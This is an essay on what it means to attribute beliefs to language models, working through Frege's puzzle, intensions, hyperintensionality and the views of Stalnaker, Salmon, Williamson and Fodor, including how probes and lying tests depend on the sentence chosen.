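# Belief attribution to language models and the problem of hyperintensional content

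## What does it mean to say that a language model believes a sentence?

A belief report is a sentence of the form "M believes that S", such as "Galileo believed that the earth moves". People now make such reports about large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, saying for example that a model believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers have worried about belief reports since the German logician Gottlob Frege published a puzzle about them in 1892. Replacing a word in a report with another word for the same thing can apparently turn a true report into a false one. This puzzle applies to language models because a model's internal state is a pattern of numbers, and the person making the report chooses the sentence that describes it.

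### The parts of a belief report

The sentence "The model believes that Paris is in France" attributes an attitude (belief) with a content (that Paris is in France) to a believer (the model). It is true only if something in the machine makes it true.

When we say that a language model believes a sentence, it is unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list several candidates: the base model, a single instance of it (the model plus the text of one conversation), or the model while it inhabits a particular persona. They let models reason, split the run into branches, and measured the beliefs in each branch. The beliefs had shifted during the reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the base model's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines a related distinction, between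 a model that only plays a role and one that has actually adopted it.

The attitude matters because a system can represent the same thing in different ways. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that believing an earthquake has happened is very different from having the earthquake as a goal. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists belief as one attitude alongside desire, intention, supposition and credence, which is belief by degrees.

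In a belief report, the words after "that" are the content sentence. On the traditional view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Frege and Bertrand Russell, belief relates a believer to a proposition, the content a sentence expresses. Galileo might have put his belief as "La terra si muove", and an English speaker who says "the earth moves" expresses the same proposition. The particular sentence is therefore supposed to be dispensable, though in practice interpreters still use one to specify the belief. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a format for describing a stranger called Karl, which Chalmers suggests for logging the attitudes of AI systems. The interpreter writes that Karl believes, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence of our language expresses in a given context. If two sentences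 express the same proposition, it shouldn't matter which one the interpreter writes, but this leaves open when two sentences do express the same proposition.

### Extension, intension and finer differences

The coarsest way to compare expressions is by extension, which is what an expression picks out in the actual world. A name's extension is an object, a predicate's is a set of things, and a sentence's is a truth value. "Paris is in France" and "Snow is white" are both true, so they have the same extension, although they mean different things.

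An intension is the extension an expression has in each possible situation. For a sentence, that comes to the set of situations in which it is true:

int(S) = {w : S is true in situation w}

The sentences about Paris and snow have different intensions, since the borders of France could have run elsewhere while snow stayed white. "Snow is white" and "The proposition that snow is white is true" have the same intension. Sentences with the same intension always have the same extension, because the actual situation is one of the possible ones, but sentences with the same extension can have different intensions.

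A distinction is hyperintensional if it separates sentences that have the same intension, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing". People are more inclined to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first sentence than when they hear the second.

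We can test a phrase by putting it in front of a sentence, replacing that sentence with another that shares some property with it, and seeing whether the truth value of the whole can change. With "it is not the case that", the truth value stays the same as long as the two sentences have the same extension. With "necessarily", having the same extension isn't enough. "Necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" is true and "Necessarily, snow is white" is false, though both embedded sentences are true. But having the same intension is enough. A phrase H is hyperintensional if H(A) and H(B) can differ in truth value even when int(A) = int(B). "Lois believes that" seems to be hyperintensional.

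### Lois Lane

The standard example treats the Superman stories as fact. Lois Lane admires Superman and works alongside Clark Kent, and she has no idea that they are the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out the argument:

1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The last step uses a rule that lets us replace one name with another when we know that both stand for the same thing. The rule works elsewhere. For example, if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so does Constantinople. But here it leads from two truths to what sounds like a falsehood.

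Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, which explains why she never draws the conclusion herself. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument, because her knowing it was not one of the premises.

The main reason to think that line 2 is true and line 3 false is that Lois accepts "Superman can fly" and rejects "Clark Kent can fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, states two principles that connect accepting a sentence with believing what it expresses. Disquotation is the principle that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Converse disquotation is the principle that someone who in the same way denies a sentence, or withholds acceptance from it, does not believe what it expresses.

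On Kripke's account, a proper name stands for the same individual in every possible situation, so "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are true in the same situations and have the same intension. If Lois believes only one of them, belief reports are hyperintensional.

Line 3 can also be read as true. "Superman is someone who Lois believes can fly" seems to be about the man, whatever we call him, and if he is Clark Kent, then Clark Kent is someone who Lois believes can fly. On this transparent reading, swapping names for the same thing cannot change whether the report is true, whereas on the opaque reading it can. (Philosophers also call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings.) Someone making a transparent report picks whatever name suits the audience, so Lois's protest that she would never put it that way is evidence against the report only on the opaque reading. Some philosophers,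 whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Russellians, go further and hold that the argument is sound and Lois does believe that Clark can fly, though she wouldn't use those words.

### What there is inside a language model

Lois has a mind, whatever exactly that involves. For a language model it is less obvious where to look.

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a model processes the text "The cat sat on the". It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "cat" carries no information about the neighbouring tokens. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention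 adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a further calculation refines the result. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next, presumably high for "mat" and low for "aardvark". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Engineers set the weights by showing the network an enormous amount of text and adjusting them, little by little, so that the network gives higher probability to the token that actually follows. More training then turns this text-completer into a chatbot that follows instructions. A system trained to predict tokens may do more than predict tokens, so its training doesn't show that it cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking the objective that shaped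 a system for a full description of what the system does.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular text to a prediction. They exist only for that computation, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Beliefs can likewise be standing or active. People have a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and they also sometimes actively judge that something is so. Chalmers would look for standing beliefs in a network's weights and active ones in its activations, and Goldstein and Levinstein make the same division. If a model has a standing belief about Paris, it is in the weights, mixed in with everything else left there by training. When the model is asked about Paris, its activations may contain an active version of that belief.

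Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, which is a small, separate classifier. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how they build one to detect truth. They feed the model a sentence like "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activations at some layer and label them "true". They do the same for many more sentences, using the label "false" for ones like "Russia is smaller than Hungary". Then they train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "true" when the sum passes a threshold. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

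A probe's success is limited evidence of belief. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so careful researchers also alter the activations and check that the output changes to match. And the labels don't settle which property the probe has found. Friedman and Duede note that a property like "widely believed by experts" may apply to very nearly the same sentences as truth does. A probe for that property could get almost the same score on the same data.

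### When a state counts as a belief

Two views of belief recur in this debate. According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) put it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system's internal workings are not directly relevant. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation that carries the right content, can cause things, and plays the right role in how the system works.

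Neither definition mentions consciousness, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that an interpretationist can attribute attitudes to very simple creatures. Many writers are still uneasy about the word "belief" and speak of "belief-like" states instead. Chalmers similarly uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes", which covers even a thermostat, since it in some sense represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This looser vocabulary lets researchers study what a model represents without first settling whether it has a mind, or beliefs in any fuller sense.

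Looser terms such as "belief-like state" don't solve the problem of content, though. A belief-like state still has to represent something as being the case, and someone still has to choose a sentence to specify what it represents.

### The extension-matching rule

Suppose, then, that a model has a state which plays the role of a belief, by whichever standard one prefers. How much must that state have in common with a sentence before it is correct to say that the model believes that sentence? Any answer of the following form is a matching rule:

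M believes S if and only if M has a belief state that shares property X with S.

The least demanding candidate for X considered so far is extension. If a state of the model has the same extension as a sentence, does the model believe that sentence? The extension-matching rule answers yes, and adds that nothing less will do:

M believes S if and only if M has a belief state b such that ext(b) = ext(S).

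For a whole sentence, ext is its truth value. One can also apply the rule to each part of S, requiring the state to concern the object the name refers to and the set of things the predicate applies to.

Hardly anyone would defend the rule in this bare form, and it soon runs into trouble, but it is worth stating because it is close to what goes into a measurement with a probe. The probe's training sentences are labeled "true" or "false", and these truth values are the sentences' extensions. Any finer information, such as what a sentence is about and how it is expressed, reaches the probe only through the activations and cannot be checked against the labels.

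### Why the choice of sentence matters in practice

Nobody can measure what a model believes without using sentences. A probe reads the activations that a particular string of words produces, and a questionnaire contains questions worded in a particular way.

Using many prompts helps to a degree. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Depending on the prompt, the model had to give a probability, make a decision, or respond to a bet. From the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons.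 This is good evidence that the replies have a common source, and the method avoids treating any one reply as the belief itself. But the prompts differ mainly in the task they give the model. The experimenters chose beforehand which proposition the number measures belief in, for instance that a certain player is the werewolf, and they had to use some name or description to refer to that player.

The choice between transparent and opaque belief reports has clearer consequences in tests for lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses work that counts a model as lying when it states something it believes to be false. To apply that definition, a tester has to establish what the model believes before classifying anything it says. Suppose Lois, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, tells a colleague, "Clark Kent can't fly".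 If the tester accepts a transparent report of her beliefs, she believes that he can fly and has therefore lied, whereas on the opaque reading she has made an honest mistake. A tester who uses one sentence to establish a model's belief and then compares that belief with an output worded differently has to make the same choice, and an honest model could fail the test as a result.

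## How much must a model's state share with a sentence before the model believes it?

If a matching rule requires a model's state to share too little with a sentence, the model will count as believing things it shows no sign of believing, but if the rule requires too much, hardly any two believers will believe the same thing. The extension-matching rule requires too little, so it makes sense to start with it and strengthen the requirement step by step.

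### Truth values and coextensive parts

If a sentence's extension is its truth value, one true belief is enough to give a model all the others:

1. The model believes that Paris is in France, so it has a belief state whose extension is True.
2. Let S be any true sentence whatever. The extension of S is also True.
3. The state and S have the same extension, so the model believes S.

If sharing a truth value with a sentence were enough for believing it, a model with one true belief would believe every truth, including the exact number of grains of sand on some beach. Likewise, a model with one false belief would believe every falsehood. There would be only four kinds of believer: those who believe nothing, all and only the truths, all and only the falsehoods, or everything. Frege held that a sentence stands for its truth value, but he thought that words stand for something different inside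 a belief report.

The rule does better when we apply it to the parts of a sentence. To believe that Rex has a heart, a model would need a state that concerns Rex and the set of things with hearts. "Snow is white" concerns other things, so the argument above no longer works. But suppose, as philosophers usually do, that every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. Then "has a heart" and "has kidneys" have the same extension, and the rule implies that anyone who believes Rex has a heart also believes Rex has kidneys. A child who has felt a dog's heartbeat but never heard of kidneys is a counterexample. The rule also makes beliefs about Rex depend on irrelevant facts about other animals. If one animal somewhere were born with a heart and no kidneys, the two sets would differ, and a model would lose its belief that Rex has kidneys even though nothing in the model had changed.

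If the rule covers descriptions as well as names, the original problem comes back too. "The number that is 1 if snow is white and 0 if it isn't" picks out the number 1, and so does "the number that is 1 if Paris is in France and 0 if it isn't". We can build such a description from any truth. A model that believes the first of these numbers is 1 would have to believe the same of all the others, and believing all the truths themselves would then take very little further inference.

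The usual remedy is to consider possible situations as well as the actual one. In some of them a creature has a heart but no kidneys, so the two predicates have different intensions. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* how this idea transformed the subject in less than a decade, and how logicians, linguists, computer scientists and economists found uses for it.

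### One belief for all of mathematics

With intension as the shared property, the rule becomes:

M believes S if and only if M has a belief state b such that int(b) = int(S).

Write W for the set of all possible situations. Two and two make four in all of them, and every other mathematical truth holds in all of them as well:

int("2 + 2 = 4") = W = int("97 × 89 = 8633")

Suppose a model believes a sentence whenever its belief state has the same intension as the sentence, meaning that both are true in the same possible situations. A model that believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would then also believe that 97 × 89 = 8633, along with every theorem that nobody has yet proved, because all of these are true in every situation. Mathematical falsehoods also share an intension, because they are true in no situation. A model that wrongly believes that 97 × 89 = 8623 would therefore also believe that 2 + 2 =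 5.

In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) says it seems clear that a person can believe that seventeen is prime without believing that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight angle. He nevertheless defends a coarse-grained account on which these two beliefs have the same content.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. In *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, Stern reconstructs an argument that the philosopher Scott Soames published in 1987. The ancients called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus without knowing that both are the planet Venus.

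1. The ancients believed that "Hesperus" stands for Hesperus and "Phosphorus" stands for Phosphorus.
2. So they believed that "Hesperus" stands for Hesperus and "Phosphorus" stands for Hesperus.
3. So they believed all of that, and also that there is something both names stand for.
4. So they believed that there is something both names stand for.

Line 2 replaces one name with another that stands for the same planet in every possible situation, so the intension stays the same. Let A be what the ancients believe according to line 2. Line 3 adds a claim B that follows from A. B is true wherever A is true, so int(A and B) = int(A) ∩ int(B) = int(A). Line 4 relies on the assumption that whoever believes a conjunction believes each half of it, which means the ancients believe B. But they would have denied that the two names stand for one thing.

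Stern adds an example that doesn't need the assumption about conjunctions. A brilliant friend tells Max that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Max believes the friend but doesn't know what the conjecture is. If a sentence always has the same intension as the statement that it is true, Max already believes that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Anyone can put a language model in Max's position by telling it that some new theorem is true without stating the theorem.

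Some philosophers respond by adding impossible situations, including ones in which 97 × 89 is not 8633. Bjerring and Schwarz argue in *Granularity problems* that this sacrifices most of what made possible situations attractive. They also argue that the objections to very coarse contents have counterparts that apply to very fine ones. Stern worries that adding impossible situations is ad hoc, since a theorist who counts any collection of sentences as a situation can fit any pattern of belief.

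### The same objects in the same structure

"2 + 2 = 4" and "97 × 89 = 8633" are about different numbers, which suggests another way to distinguish them. On a view that goes back to Russell, a proposition is a structure made up of the things it is about. The proposition that Cicero denounced Catiline contains Cicero himself, Catiline, and the relation of denouncing. If a belief state has to share this structure with the sentence, a model can believe one truth of arithmetic without believing another.

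The rule still can't distinguish "Cicero denounced Catiline" from "Tully denounced Catiline". Cicero and Tully are two names for one Roman orator, so the two sentences have the same objects and relation in the same structure. A student might read about Cicero at school and about Tully in an old book and never connect them. Philosophers call this a Frege case, in which a believer has two representations of one thing and doesn't know they represent the same thing. By the rule, if the student believes that Cicero denounced Catiline, the student also believes that Tully did, even while firmly denying it.

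Frege's puzzle also concerned identity statements. "Cicero is Cicero" is trivial, but "Cicero is Tully" can be informative. If each name contributes only the man it names, both sentences express the same proposition, and it is hard to see how one can be more informative than the other. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of presenting the referent. He thought that words in a belief report refer to their usual senses, so the two reports about the student concern different things and can differ in truth value.

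For a long time most philosophers accepted something like this. Kripke and others then argued that names have no such senses, and Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, raises a further difficulty about the word "I". He imagines saying to someone, "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955." The sense of "I" is presumably the way each of us thinks of ourselves. If that sense were part of the belief he attributes, he would be telling the other person that they have a belief about their own birthday, but no English speaker can hear the sentence that way.

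Williamson sets out a formal problem for Russellian structures. Let O be an operation that makes one proposition out of another, as negation does. If propositions have as much structure as sentences, O(p) = O\*(p\*) only if O = O\* and p = p\*. Performing O₁ and then O₂ amounts to a single operation C, with C(p) = O₂(O₁(p)). By the same principle, C = O₂ and p = O₁(p). Since O₁ could be any operation, it follows that no operation ever turns a proposition into a different one. Kit Fine replies that the principle holds only for basic operations, and that combining operations never gives a basic one. Williamson doubts that anyone can say which operations are basic, since we can define "and" using "or" and "not", and just as easily define "or" using "and" and "not".

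### Synonyms, and one name used twice

In 1947 Rudolf Carnap proposed that two sentences can replace each other in a belief report if they are intensionally isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure and their corresponding parts have the same intensions. "97 × 89 = 8633" and "2 + 2 = 4" fail this test because corresponding parts, such as "97" and "2", have different intensions. "Cicero" and "Tully" pass if, as Kripke argued, two names for the same person have the same intension. That is a problem for Carnap's proposal, though Kripke's view can be disputed. Synonyms pass whether or not Kripke is right.

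Benson Mates attacked the proposal in 1950 with a pair of sentences that used synonyms like "furze" and "gorse", two English words for the same prickly shrub.

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that furze is prickly believes that furze is prickly.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that furze is prickly believes that gorse is prickly.

The two sentences differ only by a synonym, so by Carnap's standard they should have the same truth value. Yet the one that repeats "furze" seems true, and the one that ends with "gorse" is false if even a single person has the doubt it mentions. A philosopher who has been thinking about Carnap's proposal might well have it. Mates's example is clever because it doesn't require anybody to be confused about shrubs. Perhaps everyone who believes that furze is prickly does believe that gorse is prickly. As long as someone is unsure whether this is so, the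 two sentences come apart. (Alonzo Church replied that such a person is really unsure about words.)

Williamson adapts Kripke's example of "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub. He imagines Penny, who learned "furze" from bushes in yellow flower and "gorse" from bushes that were brown and bare. She accepts "Furze has yellow flowers" but doesn't accept "Gorse has yellow flowers". If we concluded that Penny doesn't fully understand the words, we couldn't rely on her use of "furze" to tell us what she believes, as we happily do. Besides, very few people can recognise a kind of plant every time they see it.

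Another of Williamson's characters, Pat, is more like a language model. Pat recognises furze and gorse in exactly the same way and has forgotten how she learned either word. She is still slightly less confident that furze is gorse than that furze is furze, because there are two words and she knows that some species look alike. Nothing separates furze from gorse in her thinking except the words. A model that has learned from text also starts with two different strings of letters, and it could treat them differently just because the words differ, as Pat does.

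One of Kripke's best-known cases, published in 1979, is about Pierre, who grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and sincerely says "London is not pretty", without realizing that London is Londres. Kripke applies the disquotation principle, by which people believe what they sincerely accept, and a principle of translation, by which a translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty, though he is rational and logic alone could not show him his mistake. If we add converse disquotation, by which people believe only what they accept, we contradict ourselves, because Pierre does not accept "London is pretty" and so does not believe it. Kripke's argument relies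 on translation and never replaces one name with another that has the same reference.

The other case involves only one language and one name. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist, and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski, who is in fact the same man. Peter doesn't expect politicians to be musical, so he assumes that this is someone else and rejects "Paderewski had musical talent" when people are discussing the statesman.

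Peter's case is a problem for matching rules in general. He accepts the sentence, so he has a belief state that matches it in truth value, intension, structure and synonymy, yet he also rejects it. Requiring a match in some stronger semantic property could not help, because a sentence shares all its semantic properties with itself. Requiring the same words would also be far too strict, since Galileo could then not have believed that the earth moves. Jerry Fodor concluded from this pattern that the form of a believer's representation matters as well as its meaning, while Quine, Church and Davidson each rethought how belief reports work.

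### Are the missing beliefs about words?

Stalnaker instead keeps a coarse shared property and denies that the counterexamples are genuine. On his account of belief content, a state carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and the believer would not have been in that state otherwise. Since beliefs can be false, he takes a state to represent that P if it would carry this information under normal conditions. For the state to be a belief, the information must also be available to guide what the believer does.

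This account doesn't require a believer to store a sentence. Stalnaker's Angus says that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, and he goes to Liverpool when he wants the shorter trip. If we learned that Angus stores the geography as a mental map, we would still say he believes this. Likewise, a report of what a language model believes would not be a claim about the format of its internal states.

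A belief can still come from a sentence. Stalnaker borrows an example from Daniel Dennett about someone who has never heard of Berdichev and reads that Balzac was married there. The reader is then in a state that carries information about Berdichev, because what people say is normally true. If the writer's word "Berdichev" had referred to Novokuznetsk, the same internal state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. A language model gets nearly all its information this way, so if Stalnaker is right, its lack of eyes and ears doesn't prevent it from having beliefs about places.

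Stalnaker explains the counterexamples as ignorance about meaning. If someone believes one sentence but not another with the same intension, he argues, they don't realise that the intensions are the same, so they must not know what at least one of the sentences means. For instance, if O'Leary doesn't believe that all woodchucks are groundhogs, he doesn't know that "woodchuck" and "groundhog" are words for the same animal.

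This sounds wrong for Hesperus and Phosphorus, whose identity seems to be a matter of astronomy. Stalnaker answers that a fact about what a word stands for can also be a fact about the world. If you know two Johns and someone tells you that John is under the bed, you learn who is there by finding out which John they meant. Similarly, people who learn that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" stand for the same planet learn something about how the solar system is arranged.

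Stalnaker imagines English speakers who count in base eight and don't have the words "eight" and "nine". Their "ten" is our eight, and their "one hundred" is our sixty-four. A child in this community says, "Twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred." In our notation, that is 22 × 64 = 1408. Both statements are true and concern the same numbers. Yet it seems wrong to say that the child believes that twenty-two times sixty-four is fourteen hundred and eight, because the child found the answer by putting two zeros after 26. Stalnaker concludes that ordinary arithmetical beliefs are partly about the notation.

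Suppose a language model wrongly answers that 97 × 89 is 8623. On Stalnaker's view, it has made an error about numerals by taking "97 × 89" and "8623" to stand for the same number. That is quite plausible for a system that receives numbers only as strings of symbols, but it has consequences that someone might not want. If the same model gets "ninety-seven times eighty-nine" right, it has a correct belief about a different notation, and the two answers don't contradict each other. A user who corrects the model has also told it something about symbols.

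However, suppose the model has correct beliefs about what each digit stands for, how a digit's position affects its value, and what the multiplication sign means. In every possible situation where the notation works that way, "97 × 89" stands for 8633. So if these beliefs form a single body of information, it already includes the fact that "97 × 89" stands for 8633, which the model was supposed to lack.

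In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker answers that a believer's beliefs need not form a single body. They can lie in separate compartments, each guiding different behaviour. One can represent a compartment as the set F of possible situations that fit everything believed in it. A believer then believes S in that compartment if F ⊆ int(S). A person's beliefs about the rules of notation may be spread over several compartments, and calculating combines them. Pierre can have one compartment in which London is pretty and another in which it isn't. But compartments alone don't distinguish mathematical truths from one another, because they all have the intension W, which contains every F. For those, Stalnaker still needs the claim about notation.

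On this view, different prompts may draw on different compartments of a language model. That could well be true, but a theorist who claims it has to identify the compartments using evidence other than the model's answers. Otherwise, any inconsistency could be explained by adding another compartment.

Stalnaker also considers tying belief reports to the sentences that a believer would accept. He objects that this would leave out thinkers who don't speak, and describes solitary Martians who observe, calculate and reason but never communicate. A Martian might have worked out that seventeen is prime but not yet a theorem about triangles, and since it never communicates, the difference can't lie in how it would express itself. The objection has less force for language models, since nearly everything they do is produce text.

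Soames's argument remains a challenge. According to Stern, Stalnaker can explain why we resist the substitution in line 2, because the ancients thought the two names stood for different things and so took the sentences to mean different things. But the claim in line 4 is that there is something both names stand for, and the ancients seem to have understood that just as we do. Stern doesn't think this rules out every explanation of Stalnaker's kind, but it is not obvious what a successful one would be.

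### True but misleading reports

Nathan Salmon and Soames are Russellians, so they accept that the student believes that Tully denounced Catiline. They hold that saying so is true but misleading, because a speaker who uses "Tully" suggests that the student would accept the sentence containing that name. Salmon distinguishes the information a sentence semantically encodes, which is the same for "Tully" and "Cicero", from the information it pragmatically imparts.

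Salmon also holds that people believe propositions under guises, which are ways of thinking of them. Someone believes a proposition if they accept it under at least one guise, even if they reject it under another. Peter believes under one guise that Paderewski had musical talent, and believes under another that he did not. Peter isn't irrational, because he can't tell that the two beliefs contradict each other. The guises explain his behaviour, but they are not part of what he believes.

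An example of Jennifer Saul's, which Heck discusses in *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, supports this approach. People who know that Clark is Superman will say "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out", but they won't say "Superman went into the phone booth, and Superman came out". Yet neither sentence is about anyone's beliefs, and most philosophers agree that the two have the same truth value. So our reluctance to swap two names doesn't always mean that swapping them would turn a truth into a falsehood.

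Heck replies that belief reports differ from the phone booth sentences. The only evidence that the swap matters in the phone booth sentences is how people talk. For belief reports, there is also an argument from the nature of belief. Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, knows that Superman is allergic to kryptonite and keeps trying to expose him to it, but he never hides any in Clark Kent's desk because he doesn't know that Clark is allergic. Heck argues that the belief about Superman and the belief about Clark are distinct, and that explaining why people talk as they do doesn't show otherwise.

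Williamson makes a different objection, even though he agrees that substitution preserves truth. People say it is false that Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers, rather than merely avoiding the claim. A misleading suggestion doesn't normally make people call a sentence false. "The Professor is sober this morning" suggests that the Professor is often drunk, but someone who knows that he never drinks wouldn't deny that he is sober this morning.

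On Salmon's view, a language model can acquire beliefs easily. A model that accepts a claim under one odd wording believes it, and if it rejects the claim under twenty others, it may well believe the opposite too. Both belief reports would be true, but neither would help predict the model's next answer. All the useful information would be in the guises, so the view would need an account of what a guise is in a model. The test for lying discussed earlier would also need changing, because a model in this position can hardly answer without stating something it believes to be false.

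### Overfitting and underfitting

Williamson's position is more radical than Salmon's, since he goes back to intensions. He thinks that our judgments about belief reports come from a heuristic, a quick method that usually works. *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* describes it this way: speakers believe something if and only if they assent to the sentence for it. This gives inconsistent results for Pierre. Williamson thinks it more likely that the heuristic has failed than that belief itself is incoherent or that some complicated theory makes every judgment true.

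Williamson calls the complicated theories overfitted. A scientist who keeps adding adjustable terms to an equation can make it fit nearly every data point, but some of the points are errors, so the equation tends to predict new data badly. Williamson thinks philosophers do the same when they introduce finer contents to fit each new judgment about what somebody believes. He notes that after more than three decades of such theories, no systematic framework has become established.

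He also has a positive argument for coarse contents. Someone looks at a tree and says, "This tree is dead." What the person sees supports the statement, although one is visual and the other verbal. If each content had the structure of its own format, it would be hard to explain how one could support the other. If both contents are sets of situations, standard probability theory explains it easily. The visual experience makes the statement probable if the statement is true in most of the situations that fit the experience, weighted by their probability. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, shows that a probabilistic theory can also make finer distinctions, by letting people revise their views about what makes a statement true when they learn that it is true. Evidence can then bear differently on statements with the same intension.

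Williamson accepts that wording affects reasoning. From "If that is gorse, that is prickly" and "That is gorse", anyone can conclude "That is prickly". If the second premise is instead "That is furze", the contents are the same, but a rational person who isn't sure that furze is gorse won't draw the conclusion. He treats guises as correction terms, which we add when the simple theory predicts someone's reasoning badly.

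Williamson rejects Salmon's idea that believing something under one guise is enough for believing it. Many people are over 90 per cent confident that George Orwell wrote *1984* and less than 10 per cent confident that Eric Blair did, though Blair was Orwell's real name. If confidence under one guise were confidence outright, these people would give one proposition two incompatible probabilities. Williamson instead holds that attributions of belief are vague, and that nobody has a good theory of how people's attitudes under various guises combine to determine what they believe. This matters for measuring a model's degree of belief. If a model gave 0.9 for Orwell and 0.1 for Blair, Williamson's theory would not determine which number to report, or whether to report some average.

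The theory implies that a model believes that 97 × 89 = 8633 if and only if it believes that 2 + 2 = 4. So a user who sees the model get the product wrong, and says that it believes only the simpler sum, has been misled by the assent heuristic. But the user wanted to know what the model reliably gets right, and we would need the correction terms every time to work that out.

Philosophers who favour finer contents reply that a theory can also be underfitted, or too simple to explain important data. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" seem to differ in content even without a special case like Pierre's, and they still do after someone explains the theory of heuristics. Stern, who raises both dangers, compares the appeal to heuristics to a "get out of jail free" card, available whenever other explanations fail. Jago, in *A Granular Synthesis*, argues for contents of medium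 grain, finer than intensions but coarser than the contents that impossible situations allow.

Stern's own proposal keeps the contents of belief coarse but treats believing as a relation between a believer, a proposition and a way of believing it. The context of a belief report determines which way is relevant. The ancients can then believe a proposition in the way associated with "Phosphorus" and fail to believe it in the way associated with "Hesperus". Stern admits that he has yet to say much about what ways of believing are. Williamson objects that such theories predict meanings that sentences don't have. If Williamson says "Someone thinks that I am a physicist", the most obvious way of believing the proposition is the one associated with the words "I am a physicist". Only Williamson can believe it in that way, so the sentence should have a reading on which it is true only if he himself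 thinks that he is a physicist, but it has no such reading.

| Shared property | What the rule then implies | Who accepts the implication |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value | A model with one true belief believes every truth. | Practically nobody |
| Extensions of the parts | A model that believes that Rex has a heart believes that Rex has kidneys. | Practically nobody |
| Intension | A model that believes that 2 + 2 = 4 believes that 97 × 89 = 8633, and every other mathematical truth. | Williamson; also Stalnaker, who adds that beliefs we express in arithmetic are usually about notation |
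| Same objects and properties in the same structure | A model that believes that Cicero denounced Catiline believes that Tully did. | Salmon and Soames; also Williamson, because the intensions are the same |
| Same structure, with synonymous parts | A model that believes that furze is prickly believes that gorse is prickly. | Carnap, Salmon, Soames and Williamson |
| The same words | Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, although he also rejects that sentence. | Salmon, who adds that Peter believes the opposite as well |

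## What did Fodor argue about shared meaning and belief reports?

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind, held that people think in an inner language. He also came to hold that a thought's content depends only on what its parts refer to. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary belief reports, since a student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man can believe that Cicero denounced Catiline and deny that Tully did. Fodor answered that two beliefs can have the same content and still be different beliefs.

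He developed this position over thirty years and never set out the whole argument in one place. "Propositional Attitudes" (1978) argues for inner sentences. A 1980 paper about computation claims that we can't explain behaviour unless we distinguish between different beliefs, or different desires, about the same thing. "Substitution Arguments and the Individuation of Beliefs", which Fodor reprinted in a 1990 collection, moves from that claim to a view about content. He defended the result in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) and *LOT 2* (2008). The numbered argument about Oedipus below is a reconstruction from several of these texts.

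### Why the objects of belief might be sentences

"Propositional Attitudes" starts from five conditions on a theory of belief and desire. Protevi (2016), in *Jerry Fodor, "Propositional Attitudes"*, a handout for students, lists them:

1. Believing is a relation between a believer and something believed.
2. The theory should explain why verbs like "believe" work so much like verbs like "say".
3. It should explain how someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful and the morning star ugly, although both are Venus.
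4. The things people believe should have logical form.
5. The theory should fit what psychologists discover about mental processes.

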